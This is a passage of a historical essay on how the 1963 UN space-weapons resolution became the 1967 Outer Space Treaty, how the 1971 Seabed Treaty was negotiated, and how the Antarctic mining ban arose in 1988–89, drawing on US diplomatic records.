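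The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked a declared ban. They thought weapons in orbit might soon compete with missiles launched from land and submarines. They also feared that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent and give the Soviets time to develop an orbital weapon in secret. The Central Intelligence Agency worried that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy overruled these objections on 2 October 1962. Two weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats rejected the American approach and tied any ban to the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia.

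Moscow dropped that condition within a year. Mexico put forward a draft treaty in June 1963, and on 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space "here and now." The next day, Kennedy welcomed the chance of an agreement. The two governments agreed on the substance but still had to decide what form the agreement would take.

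### The meeting of 8 October 1963

The Committee of Principals, the senior officials who handled arms control, discussed this on 8 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records the discussion in detail. Rusk began by saying that the administration was not thinking of a treaty or formal agreement, but that it could probably not avoid a General Assembly resolution, whatever it thought of one. Later in the meeting, Richard Gardner, another State Department official, said that Mexico and Canada were likely to introduce a resolution whether or not the United States did.

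Rusk was worried partly about the pace of agreements with the Soviet Union. The two countries were still at odds over Berlin, Laos and Vietnam, and he thought a run of agreements on lesser matters might create an illusion of progress. William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that some in Congress felt the administration was rushing. Gromyko wanted something as close to a formal agreement as possible. Rusk planned to tell him that the United States had too many constitutional problems to make one at that time.

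Late in the meeting, Under Secretary of State George Ball arrived from a talk with Kennedy. The president was doubtful about anything that looked like two agreed statements or an executive agreement, a binding agreement that a president makes without a Senate vote. He thought that a General Assembly resolution "would avoid Congressional problems" and that other countries could introduce it. He wanted to know whether the United States could control the text. The officials settled on a resolution whose wording Washington and Moscow would agree in advance and protect from amendment. A few of them were uneasy about how this would look at home. General Barksdale Hamlett, who represented the Joint Chiefs, wondered whether Congress would still treat it as an agreement.

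The sharpest exchange was about which weapons to name. The Joint Chiefs preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons." Hamlett said the phrase was broader, but he also explained that the Chiefs had wanted to keep the right to place small nuclear weapons in orbit, presumably on the argument that a small warhead does not cause mass destruction. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, understood the Chiefs to mean satellites armed to shoot down missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting instead describes the weapons as anti-satellite systems.

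Wiesner objected that nobody could write a definition separating the two cases, because twenty small warheads could hit a city as surely as one large one. He added that few objects were then in orbit, so the sudden appearance of 100 to 500 would reveal a Soviet deployment. The United States would lose that warning if the agreement made nuclear-armed defensive satellites legitimate. Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why they needed to leave the interpretation open. Rusk ended the argument by saying that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not answer "yes" when asked, it had better not enter the arrangement at all. Hamlett agreed with him.

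They also looked for a way to withdraw from the commitment. Rusk suggested borrowing from the withdrawal clause of the test ban, which lets a party leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. He disliked a draft that gave "technological advance" as a ground for withdrawal, because it seemed to imply that the United States would put a weapon in space as soon as it had built one. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, warned against copying the test ban too closely, since people would then ask why this was not a treaty as well. Nitze asked why a declaration of intentions needed a termination clause at all. The *Editorial Note* reports that they eventually agreed to replace the clause with an American statement accompanying the resolution.

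Nitze then proposed telling Congress that the resolution was not an obligation. Rusk cautioned him that the Soviets would use the same argument. Rusk said it was only a resolution, but the United States was "starting at the bottom of the ladder" of obligations and would see how far up it went. Foster had already remarked that they might eventually come back to a treaty.

### Resolutions 1884 and 1962

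Mexico submitted the agreed text, and the Assembly adopted it by acclamation on 17 October 1963. Resolution 1884, the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomes the statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction in space. It also "solemnly calls upon" all states to keep such weapons out of orbit, off celestial bodies and out of space "in any other manner," and not to encourage or take part in such conduct by others. The text covers nuclear weapons as well as other weapons of mass destruction, so it did not leave the loophole for small warheads that the Joint Chiefs had wanted.

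On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1962, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It repeated and extended the principles of 1961. States may not acquire territory in space by use or occupation, and they are responsible for what their companies do there and liable for damage their spacecraft cause. A government that expects an experiment to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities should consult them first. This rule would have applied to a test with side effects like those of Starfish Prime. The declaration also described astronauts as envoys of mankind whom all states should help in an emergency.

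None of these legal principles concerned nuclear weapons, and the ban on those remained a separate call for restraint.

Some American planners took the difference between a resolution and a binding treaty seriously. The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written by a committee of twenty officials "from the perspective of 1963," advised that the United States should keep weapons of mass destruction out of space as long as the Soviet Union did. But if the United States developed an orbital weapon that radically changed the military situation in its favor, officials should consider deploying it "so long as there were no binding international agreement prohibiting it." The committee did not foresee such a weapon, but it plainly thought that a treaty would rule out an option that was otherwise open.

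### The orbital rockets of 1965

The resolution got its first test in May and November 1965, when the Soviet Union paraded missiles through Moscow that it called orbital rockets. The news agency Tass quoted a marshal's claim that their warheads could strike on their first or any later orbit of the Earth. *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a secret paper that American officials prepared for the Geneva disarmament talks, estimated that the missiles were nowhere near ready for service and that the Soviets were displaying them mainly for psychological effect. The officials could not say that the parades had violated the resolution, because the Soviets had not put the missiles on display into orbit.

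Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, raised the matter privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 15 November. He said the Soviet statements seemed contrary to the spirit of the resolution and asked Moscow to reaffirm the resolution in public. Dobrynin replied on 8 December. He said the resolution called on states not to launch objects carrying nuclear weapons, and "not a word was said therein about banning the development, construction, production" of such weapons, or their acceptance by armed forces. He then accused the United States of planning to study bombing from orbit with its Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station that President Lyndon Johnson had announced in August. Thompson denied it. Dobrynin laughed and said the Soviets had explained their statement and now the Americans were explaining theirs.

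Dobrynin also gave Thompson most of what he had asked for. He said the Soviet Union would strictly observe the resolution on the understanding that other states did the same. The Soviet newspaper Pravda printed a similar commitment on 9 December, and the State Department announced Dobrynin's assurance the next day. The resolution therefore gave the United States grounds for a complaint and wording that the Soviets could repeat, but it gave neither government a legal objection to the other's preparations.

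### Why a treaty became acceptable by 1966

The Americans returned to the idea of a treaty more because of the Moon than because of the danger of bombs in orbit. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Assembly that a treaty on celestial bodies would really be needed within a few years. Within weeks the Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American lander followed that spring. State Department lawyers feared that astronauts might arrive before governments had formally ruled out territorial claims. Such claims, according to a department paper that Buono quotes, "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth." Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee had also warned that states that voted against a resolution would not accept it as law.

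Other obstacles had shrunk since 1963. At the October meeting, Rusk had noticed that the Soviets seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance satellites, since they were launching their own. This removed the CIA's main objection to negotiating publicly about military uses of space. American officials had also supported the 1963 resolution because they estimated that US tracking systems could detect launchings and devices in orbit, according to a negotiating history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (cited here as FAS). The Johnson administration now wanted a visible agreement. Rusk told Goldberg that a quick treaty would show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam.

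Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and Goldberg visited the Soviet mission on 11 May to explain the American points. He reported the visit in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966), which enclosed the American draft. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft, also on 16 June. Goldberg later estimated that the two sides agreed on 80 percent of the content from the start, largely because both had taken provisions from the Antarctic Treaty and the resolutions of 1961 and 1963.

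The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered outer space as a whole. According to the United Nations minutes, the Austrian delegate in Geneva, Karl Zemanek, criticized the narrower American scope and noted that the Soviet text included provisions of Resolution 1962 that the American one left out. The American delegation quickly accepted the wider scope because, in Buono's account, it did not interfere with any American plans. This brought orbit into the treaty, along with the weapons ban of Resolution 1884. The United States thus accepted a formal agreement on bombs in orbit, which it had declined to give Gromyko three years earlier.

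### The bargaining and the part of developing countries

The legal subcommittee began work in Geneva on 12 July and by early August was deadlocked over access to installations on the Moon and over ground stations that track satellites. The Soviets wanted any country that let one party use such a station to give every other party the same access. The United States had agreements with Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, and all four countries objected to losing control over who could build on their soil. Rusk warned Gromyko that their two countries might end up as the only signatories.

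In the autumn, the United States accepted visits to lunar installations on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, and in return the Soviets dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations. Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, confirmed on 8 December that the members of the space committee had agreed on a text. The General Assembly endorsed it unanimously eleven days later.

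Developing countries influenced the treaty's purpose more than its weapons clauses. The preamble to the Soviet draft said that states should explore space for the benefit of all peoples, whatever their economic or scientific development. Brazil insisted on moving these words into Article I. This made the principle binding, rather than just a guide to interpreting the treaty, but left its practical meaning unclear. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, went further, proposing that space powers provide facilities and opportunities to other countries. During the Senate hearings, J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, worried that poorer states expected free use of American communications satellites.

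Some governments wanted stricter limits on weapons than the treaty imposed. India's delegation called it "disastrous" that the ban on weapons in orbit did not extend to conventional ones. Mongolia, a Soviet ally, objected to the clauses that allowed military equipment in space exploration, arguing that weapons would follow. Neither persuaded the superpowers. The most radical proposal came from President William Tubman of Liberia, who called for a halt to space exploration for up to ten years while humanity considered whether it was ready. He reminded other governments of inventions that had promised progress and brought slavery, child labor or the atomic bomb. The negotiators did not take up his moratorium, which would have stopped the civilian programs that both superpowers were racing to complete.

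### Article IV clause by clause

Article IV of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967) contains the treaty's specific limits on weapons and military activity. Its two paragraphs cover different places and forbid different things.

The first paragraph of Article IV begins with an undertaking "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. This is nearly word for word the language of Resolution 1884, except that states now "undertake" to refrain, where the resolution "called upon" them to do so. Article IV omits the resolution's request that states refrain from encouraging or helping others, so it has no express rule against assisting a country outside the treaty.

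Each term in the clause limits the ban. "Place in orbit" does not describe an ordinary intercontinental missile, which only passes through space. In 1967, American officials stretched this reasoning to exempt the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a missile whose warhead enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circuit. "Objects carrying" nuclear weapons covers armed satellites, but not a rocket on the ground that could launch one, or the research behind it. Dobrynin had argued the same about the resolution. A nuclear reactor that powers a spacecraft is not a weapon, a distinction that mattered to American officials who wanted to protect their work on nuclear rocket engines in 1963.

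The paragraph then forbids states to install these weapons on celestial bodies or to station them in outer space "in any other manner." That phrase covers places other than the Moon and Earth orbit, such as an orbit around the Sun. "Station" suggests that the weapon stays there, so a missile in flight does not violate this clause either.

The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes." It forbids military bases, installations and fortifications there, along with military maneuvers and tests of any type of weapon. A conventional gun on the Moon would break the treaty if it were part of a base or if soldiers test-fired it. The paragraph also allows military personnel to take part in research and other peaceful work, and allows states to use any equipment or facility that peaceful exploration requires. These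 permissions mattered to both space programs, which depended on military pilots and rockets. The Soviets had questioned an American reference to "barracks" on the Moon but dropped the objection once they understood that it did not mean a military installation.

The Outer Space Treaty's list of prohibitions on the Moon resembles the one in the Antarctic Treaty, but the Antarctic list gives examples of a wider ban on "any measures of a military nature," and the Outer Space Treaty has no such phrase. To show that an unlisted military activity on the Moon is unlawful, a lawyer has to rely on the words "exclusively for peaceful purposes." Since 1962, however, American policy had distinguished peaceful uses of space from aggressive ones, so a military satellite could count as peaceful. The express ban on bases and maneuvers prevents a government from using this argument to justify a lunar garrison,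 but the treaty does not settle which unlisted military activities are banned.

Neither paragraph forbids conventional weapons in orbit. Military satellites for reconnaissance, communications, navigation and targeting are also lawful. The treaty requires states to follow international law and the United Nations Charter in space, but the restrictions on the use of force apply to attacks and do not prevent a state from stationing a weapon. A state may also test conventional weapons in orbit, because the ban on weapons tests covers only celestial bodies. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space.

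The omission of conventional weapons was deliberate. At the meeting in October 1963 Nitze had seen "no reason to tie our hands on other weapons," and the planning report written around that time advised keeping the option of using non-nuclear weapons in space against missiles and satellites. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate in 1967 that the treaty would not end American military activity in space. He expected the armed forces to work harder on anti-satellite weapons and on reconnaissance to watch for violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

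### What the non-binding step gained and risked

The clearest advantage of a resolution was speed. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 four weeks after Gromyko's offer, while the treaty took seventeen months from Johnson's proposal to entry into force, even though most of the wording was ready. A resolution was also easier to accept for officials who disliked the ban. Nitze said that a way out of the ban mattered less if the two countries were only declaring their intentions, and the Joint Chiefs, who had opposed a ban a year earlier, went along. They would have been harder to persuade if they had expected the commitment to be permanent.

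The United States and the Soviet Union had more than three years' experience with the ban before they signed it as a treaty. When the Soviet parade of orbital rockets raised doubts, they dealt with them through private talks and a public assurance. By 1966 the negotiators could include the weapons clause with little argument and spend their time on tracking stations and access to the Moon.

However, for almost four years the United States and the Soviet Union had only a General Assembly recommendation to restrain them. The planning report shows that American officials would at least have reconsidered their restraint if a decisive orbital weapon had appeared in that time. The resolution also did not lead to a treaty by itself. The American government returned to the subject because spacecraft were landing on the Moon, and its draft treaty did not cover orbit.

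Diplomats had written Resolution 1884 quickly, to record intentions that both superpowers had already announced, and they left out everything that might have caused an argument: development, conventional weapons and a definition of mass destruction. The 1967 treaty made the same words law, and so made the omissions permanent. India objected at the time, but the superpowers already had a text that suited them both and no reason to reopen it.

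The first step may not have needed to be a resolution. The Soviets had wanted a more formal agreement in October 1963, and Mexico had already supplied a draft treaty. The United States resisted, as Kennedy hoped to avoid another fight in Congress so soon after the test ban. Foster, whose agency had begun to consult members of Congress, told the same meeting that the consultations would probably be easy to complete.

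## The 1971 Seabed Treaty

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes and for the benefit of mankind. According to the magazine Resources, he did so because companies were becoming interested in seabed resources beyond any country's jurisdiction, and because he feared that governments might place nuclear weapons there. Advances in oceanography had made both uses of the seabed more plausible. No clear legal rules covered the deep seabed, and FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* describes a concern at the time that this might lead to strife.

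The seabed was legally more complicated than Antarctica or the Moon. Coastal states had rights over the continental shelf (the shallow seabed next to their shores) and disagreed about how far their territorial waters extended. Navies were also already using the ocean floor.

In December 1967 the Assembly set up a committee to study peaceful uses of the seabed, and made it permanent the following year. According to Atomic Archive, questions about weapons went to the disarmament committee in Geneva. At a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in August 1968, the United States joined every other member of the seabed committee in affirming that states should use the deep seabed only for peaceful purposes. The State Department's *UN Seabeds Committee completes work* records that the Americans also made clear that specific arms control measures were a matter for the Geneva committee.

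### The two drafts of 1969

On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty in Geneva that would have banned all military use of the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from shore. On the same day President Nixon told the American delegation to discuss what an agreement covering only weapons of mass destruction would require. The delegation had no draft of its own because officials in Washington had been arguing for almost a year about whether they wanted a treaty.

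Complete demilitarization of the seabed would have required the United States to give up far more than the Soviet Union. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones, known as SOSUS, on the ocean floor to detect submarines. Ware (1969) reported in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, while the Soviets had little or nothing there. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked in May 1968 whether Moscow knew about SOSUS, an admiral confirmed that it did, according to the State Department's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. Rusk thought that if the Soviets proposed demilitarization and the United States proposed a ban on weapons of mass destruction, the result would probably be a standoff.

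The Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty, arguing that the United States might one day need weapons on the seabed and could not reliably detect Soviet violations. They also thought a ban would favor the Soviet Union, which had more land for its missiles and poorer access to the oceans. The Defense Department doubted that anyone could define a word like "emplaced" precisely enough to avoid accidentally banning something useful, according to a memorandum enclosed with Nitze (1968), *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*.

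Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disagreed. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Smith, 1969), he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item before the Geneva committee that appeared negotiable. Later that month he told Kissinger by telephone that the United States could probably get a seabed treaty if it wanted one, according to notes that the State Department later published. The administration decided to present a draft in May, partly because the Soviet text would otherwise have been the only one before the committee when it went into recess.

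Adrian Fisher presented the American draft on 22 May. It banned fixed nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, along with their launching platforms, from the seabed more than three miles from any coast. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969), Fisher argued that total demilitarization of the seabed was "scarcely practical or attainable" because people had fought at sea since almost the beginning of history. He also urged the delegates to act quickly, because agreement might be impossible once deployments had started. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), which instructed American diplomats for their talks with allies, said the ban would not affect "such vital on-going activities as surveillance or deployment of missile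 submarines."

### Three miles or twelve

The American draft banned less than the Soviet one, but over a larger area. Fisher said that a ban starting three miles from shore would cover roughly two million more square miles of seabed than one starting at 12 miles. He added that states might find this additional strip especially tempting for nuclear weapons because it was close to shore.

The Defense Department cared about the number for a different reason. Governments were then arguing over the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water in which a coastal state is sovereign. The United States claimed three miles and the Soviet Union 12. If every state claimed 12, a strait less than 24 miles wide could lie entirely within territorial waters, and foreign warships and aircraft would need a legal right to pass through it. The United States would accept 12 miles in separate talks, but only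 in return for free passage through such straits. The Joint Chiefs feared that accepting 12 miles in a weapons treaty would concede the limit without securing that passage.

The Chiefs admitted that three miles would be extremely difficult to negotiate, and Smith's agency had favored 12 from the start. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* advised Kissinger in April that none of the disputed points was of overriding importance, since the United States would almost certainly compromise later on whatever it proposed. Keeny and Halperin also predicted part of the bargain. If the Americans began by proposing to ban only fixed weapons, they would end up also banning systems that crawled along the seabed, and in return the Soviets would stop insisting on a ban on other military activities.

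### The bargain of August and September

The Soviets dropped their proposal for complete demilitarization on 19 August. Their new draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, on condition that the United States accept the 12-mile zone. The Geneva committee postponed its recess in the hope of receiving a joint text.

Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, called the 12-mile zone "the key" and urged a quick reply. Most American allies and committee members preferred 12 miles, and he thought a three-mile zone could not be negotiated. If Washington delayed, the Soviets might go back to demanding complete demilitarization, which had given them a strong propaganda advantage. Smith also wrote that the committee needed evidence of success, or the "impatient and excluded majority in the United Nations" might challenge it.

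By 11 September the United States was ready to accept 12 miles. It protected its position on straits with a disclaimer that became Article IV, under which nothing in the treaty supports or weakens any state's position on territorial seas or continental shelves. American officials had taken the idea from the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on claims, but the seabed version is weaker because it does not stop states from making new claims.

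The Americans also agreed to drop the word "fixed," provided that both governments stated on record that the ban did not apply to submarines. The treaty did not settle how far the ban extended into the large bodies of water that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Moscow treated the White Sea as internal waters, and the Joint Chiefs feared that it would use areas as wide as the Sea of Okhotsk for weapons. If the 12-mile zone began at the outer edge of such a sea, the whole sea would be exempt. The American draft of September therefore measured the zone from the low-water line along the coast. The final text instead refers to the rules in a 1958 convention on the territorial sea, which the two governments interpreted differently.

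### Changes by Canada, Brazil and other states

The two governments presented their joint draft on 7 October 1969 and revised it three times over the next eleven months. Coastal states had few objections to the ban, but worried that foreign ships would use it to justify examining oil equipment or defenses on their continental shelves. Few of these states had the submersibles needed to check whether other countries were complying.

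Canada proposed procedures for a state without the equipment to check compliance to get help from other states or the United Nations. Brazil wanted coastal states to take part in any verification on their continental shelves. The final text partly meets both demands. It allows states to check compliance through United Nations procedures, whereas the American draft of September 1969 mentioned only a state's own means or the help of another party. It also entitles coastal states in the region to join consultations about a suspicious installation, and it requires anyone checking compliance to respect coastal states' rights over the continental shelf. But it does not oblige a government to notify the coastal state before observing. The other negotiators did not adopt Brazil's proposed system for settling disputes.

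Smaller changes addressed other delegations' concerns. The treaty restored a review conference that the United States had put in its May draft and agreed to drop in September. Article IX preserves the obligations of states in nuclear-weapon-free zones, which included many Latin American countries. Sweden pressed for a binding promise of further talks, which became Article V.

The General Assembly took up the treaty in November 1970 and commended it on 7 December by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American governments claimed rights over the sea out to 200 miles, and they probably saw a treaty based on a 12-mile zone as a threat to those claims, despite Article IV.

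The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971. To enter into force, it needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. It entered into force on 18 May 1972, when these three governments deposited theirs. Brazil, which had done much to change the text, did not ratify until 1988.

India joined the treaty in July 1973, ten months before its first nuclear test. France, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it. China joined only in February 1991, nearly nineteen years after the treaty entered into force. Its long absence is notable because Edward Wenk, who advised the White House on the oceans, had argued in 1968 that seabed weapons might be most useful to a country with a small nuclear force, and had named China as the likely example.

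### What Articles I and II forbid

Article I, as printed in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), forbids states to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed outside the coastal zone. It also bans structures and launching installations "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons." Article II sets the zone's outer limit at 12 miles.

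These rules forbid a state to dig a silo for nuclear missiles into the deep seabed, even if it leaves the silo empty. Fisher's draft had already covered empty launching platforms, in response to a Polish suggestion. By banning empty silos, the Seabed Treaty goes further than the Outer Space Treaty, which does not restrict rockets on the ground.

The word "specifically" leaves some room for argument. The United States added it in September 1969 to stress that the ban covered only facilities designed for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The treaty therefore allows a silo for conventional missiles, and a government could claim that a silo suitable for both conventional and nuclear missiles was not specifically designed for nuclear ones. Putting a nuclear warhead inside would still break the treaty.

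Article I bans nuclear mines fixed to the seabed but allows conventional ones. In 1968, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze doubted that a rule on nuclear mines would matter. He said that countries did not ordinarily lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would be ineffective in wartime. The treaty has no exception for war, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

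At the same meeting Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States would violate the proposed ban if it lost another nuclear weapon on the seabed. William Foster, Smith's predecessor, said it would not. The treaty's final wording supports Foster, since to "emplace" something normally means to put it in place on purpose.

The treaty allows a submarine carrying nuclear missiles to rest on the seabed, though Article I alone does not make this clear. In 1968 Rusk thought that a submarine at a fixed anchorage would run into difficulty under the American proposal, and Seaborg wanted officials to work out how long one could sit on the bottom. The negotiators settled the question outside the text. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), the United States would give up the word "fixed" only if the negotiating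 record showed that submersibles were to be treated like any other ships, even when anchored to the bottom or resting on it.

This understanding does not exempt vehicles that can travel only while touching the seabed. American diplomats were allowed to explain that point to their allies only if asked. A nuclear-armed crawler is illegal beyond the coastal zone even though it moves, while a missile submarine lying still beside it is legal. The distinction has little to do with how dangerous either one is, but both superpowers had missile submarines in service and nobody had a crawler.

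The treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction and facilities for them, so it allows conventional weapons and listening arrays such as SOSUS on the seabed. It also allows nuclear reactors that power underwater equipment. The United States wanted the record to show that the treaty did not affect reactors, scientific research or peaceful nuclear explosions. The law of the sea, not the treaty, governs whether one country may lay listening devices on another's continental shelf.

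Inside its own 12-mile zone, a coastal state may put nuclear weapons anywhere on the seabed. The treaty bars other states from doing so there, except beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, where the coastal state can still refuse permission.

In 1971, for example, the United States claimed a territorial sea of three miles. It could lawfully have built a nuclear installation eight miles from its coast, but Britain could not have built one there, even with American consent. With that consent, Britain could have built one two miles out. Several delegations had asked for a rule barring other states from the strip between a country's territorial waters and the 12-mile limit. Without it, the Soviet Union could have placed nuclear weapons between three and 12 miles from the American coast without breaking the treaty, because that strip was outside American territorial waters but inside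 the exempt zone.

The exception for territorial waters suited NATO. In May 1969 American diplomats had instructions to confirm, if an ally raised the question, that the alliance could still deploy weapons in its members' territorial waters with the coastal state's consent. The exception now covers more seabed than it did in 1971, because most countries, including the United States, have since extended their territorial seas to 12 miles. As a result, the strip in which the treaty restrained only foreign states has largely disappeared.

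Article I also prohibits parties from assisting, encouraging or inducing any other state to do what the article forbids. The weapons article of the Outer Space Treaty has no such rule.

### Further talks and the review conferences

When the Soviets gave up their demand for complete demilitarization of the seabed, they asked for a preamble that called for continued negotiations towards it. Smith thought they needed such a reference "as a face-saver." He proposed to "take the sting out of this" by tying the negotiations to general and complete disarmament, which nobody expected soon, and the American draft of September did so.

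Article V binds the parties to negotiate in good faith on "further measures in the field of disarmament" to prevent an arms race on the seabed. It does not mention demilitarization, set a deadline or require the talks to lead to an agreement. A government could reject a ban on listening devices and still claim to be complying with the article.

The United States had good reason to reject a ban that covered its seabed sensors. In 1969 it had refused to give them up even to get a treaty, and after 1972 it already had the treaty. The Soviets had also lost their main means of pressure, which was withholding their agreement on nuclear weapons. Further talks would have been about removing equipment that the United States was already using.

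In *Military Installations, Structures, and Devices on the Seabed*, a 1980 article later put online, Treves (2017) observed that the international community seemed to have lost interest in regulating military objects on the seabed once it had the 1971 treaty. By 1980 it was concentrating on other military uses of the sea.

Article VII required a review conference in Geneva five years after the treaty entered into force and let a majority of those attending decide whether to hold another. The parties met in 1977, 1983 and 1989 but never added a further agreement to the treaty. They planned to meet again no earlier than 1996, but in 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, concluded that further reviews were unnecessary, according to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*.

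## The Antarctic mining ban

In October 1991 the governments that run the Antarctic Treaty banned mining in Antarctica indefinitely, although nobody had ever opened a commercial mine there. The ban ruled out an economic use of the continent in advance, much as the earlier treaties had ruled out military uses of Antarctica, orbit and the seabed. In 1988 the same governments had finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, and they turned to a ban only after Australia and France refused to join the convention.

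### Why the 1959 treaty left minerals out

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. Its rule reserving the continent for peaceful purposes did not forbid mining, which is a peaceful activity. Leaving mining out made the treaty easier to agree on, because deciding who could license mines and collect royalties would have reopened the question of ownership, which the treaty had set aside.

The lack of mining rules became harder to ignore in the 1970s. In 1973 a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of natural gas, and oil prices rose steeply later that year. If a company had found a large deposit before there were rules, the state claiming that territory would have had a strong reason to enforce its claim, and other states to resist it. Rules were easier to agree on while no government knew whether it would gain or lose from them. The treaty states decided on a moratorium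 in 1976, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica*, and later spent six years negotiating a permanent arrangement. During those years, none of them seriously disputed that they had to agree on rules before any mining began.

### The 1988 minerals convention

The negotiators adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, known as CRAMRA, in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It divided mineral activity into prospecting, exploration and development, with stricter controls at each successive stage.

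Prospecting meant surveying and sampling to find areas worth exploring. A company needed no international permission for it, but its sponsoring government had to give nine months' notice. Exploration and development were forbidden unless a new Commission agreed by consensus to open the area, so any member could keep it closed by objecting. The Commission's core members were the consultative parties, the states that vote on decisions under the Antarctic Treaty.

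Once the Commission had opened an area, a Regulatory Committee would decide on each application to explore it. The committee would normally have ten members, four states with territorial claims and six without. Any state claiming the area in question would have a seat, as would the United States and the Soviet Union. Approval would require a two-thirds majority that included most of the claimants and most of the other members. A company that found minerals would then need another permit to start producing.

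The convention also set environmental conditions. An advisory committee of scientific and technical experts would assess each proposal, and nobody could approve one without enough information to judge its effects. Those effects could not include significant harm to air, water, climate or wildlife, and the operator had to show that it had safe technology and could respond to an accident. Governments could not apply for exploration permits until they had agreed on separate rules on liability for damage. Anderson's *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining* reports that some people thought these standards almost impossible to meet.

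The convention could enter into force only after sixteen consultative parties had ratified it, including every state needed to form a Regulatory Committee for any part of Antarctica. This meant that all seven claimants and both superpowers had to ratify. The rule protected the claimants from having a mining regime imposed on their territory, and it also allowed any one of them to block the convention by not ratifying it.

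### The collapse of 1989

On 22 May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign the convention and would seek a permanent ban on mining. France, the first government to express doubts, took the same position. Nineteen states signed, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, but none ratified it.

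Environmental groups had campaigned against the convention since its adoption. They feared that any procedure for approving mines, however strict, would encourage companies to apply. In Australia they put heavy pressure on a Labor government that was proud of its environmental record, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates \`Wilderness' Status for Antarctica* reported at the time that polls in France suggested as many as 17 percent of voters would choose Green candidates in the European elections that June.

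Two shipping accidents helped the campaigners. In January 1989 the Bahía Paraíso, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel. In March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The Alaskan spill's effect on Australian politics is easier to trace. The Strategist credits it with prompting the opposition leader, John Howard, to oppose the convention. Hawke would then have been attacked from both sides if he had signed. He refused, against his officials' advice, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*.

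Some Australian ministers had a different objection. Paul Keating, the treasurer, said the convention would undermine Australia's claim to 42 percent of the continent and deny the country royalties from minerals there. *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (Blay and Tsamenyi, 1990) examines both economic and environmental reasons for the refusal. The argument within the government began before the oil spills. Keating wrote to a fellow minister within days of the convention's adoption, and ministers had exchanged 22 letters about it by November 1988.

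The spills therefore cannot have started Australia's doubts, though they made it much harder for Hawke to overrule those doubts. Environmentalists opposed all mining, while Keating objected to mining that earned Australia nothing. Both could support a ban, which would bring in no royalties but would prevent an international committee from licensing mines on land that Australia considered its own.

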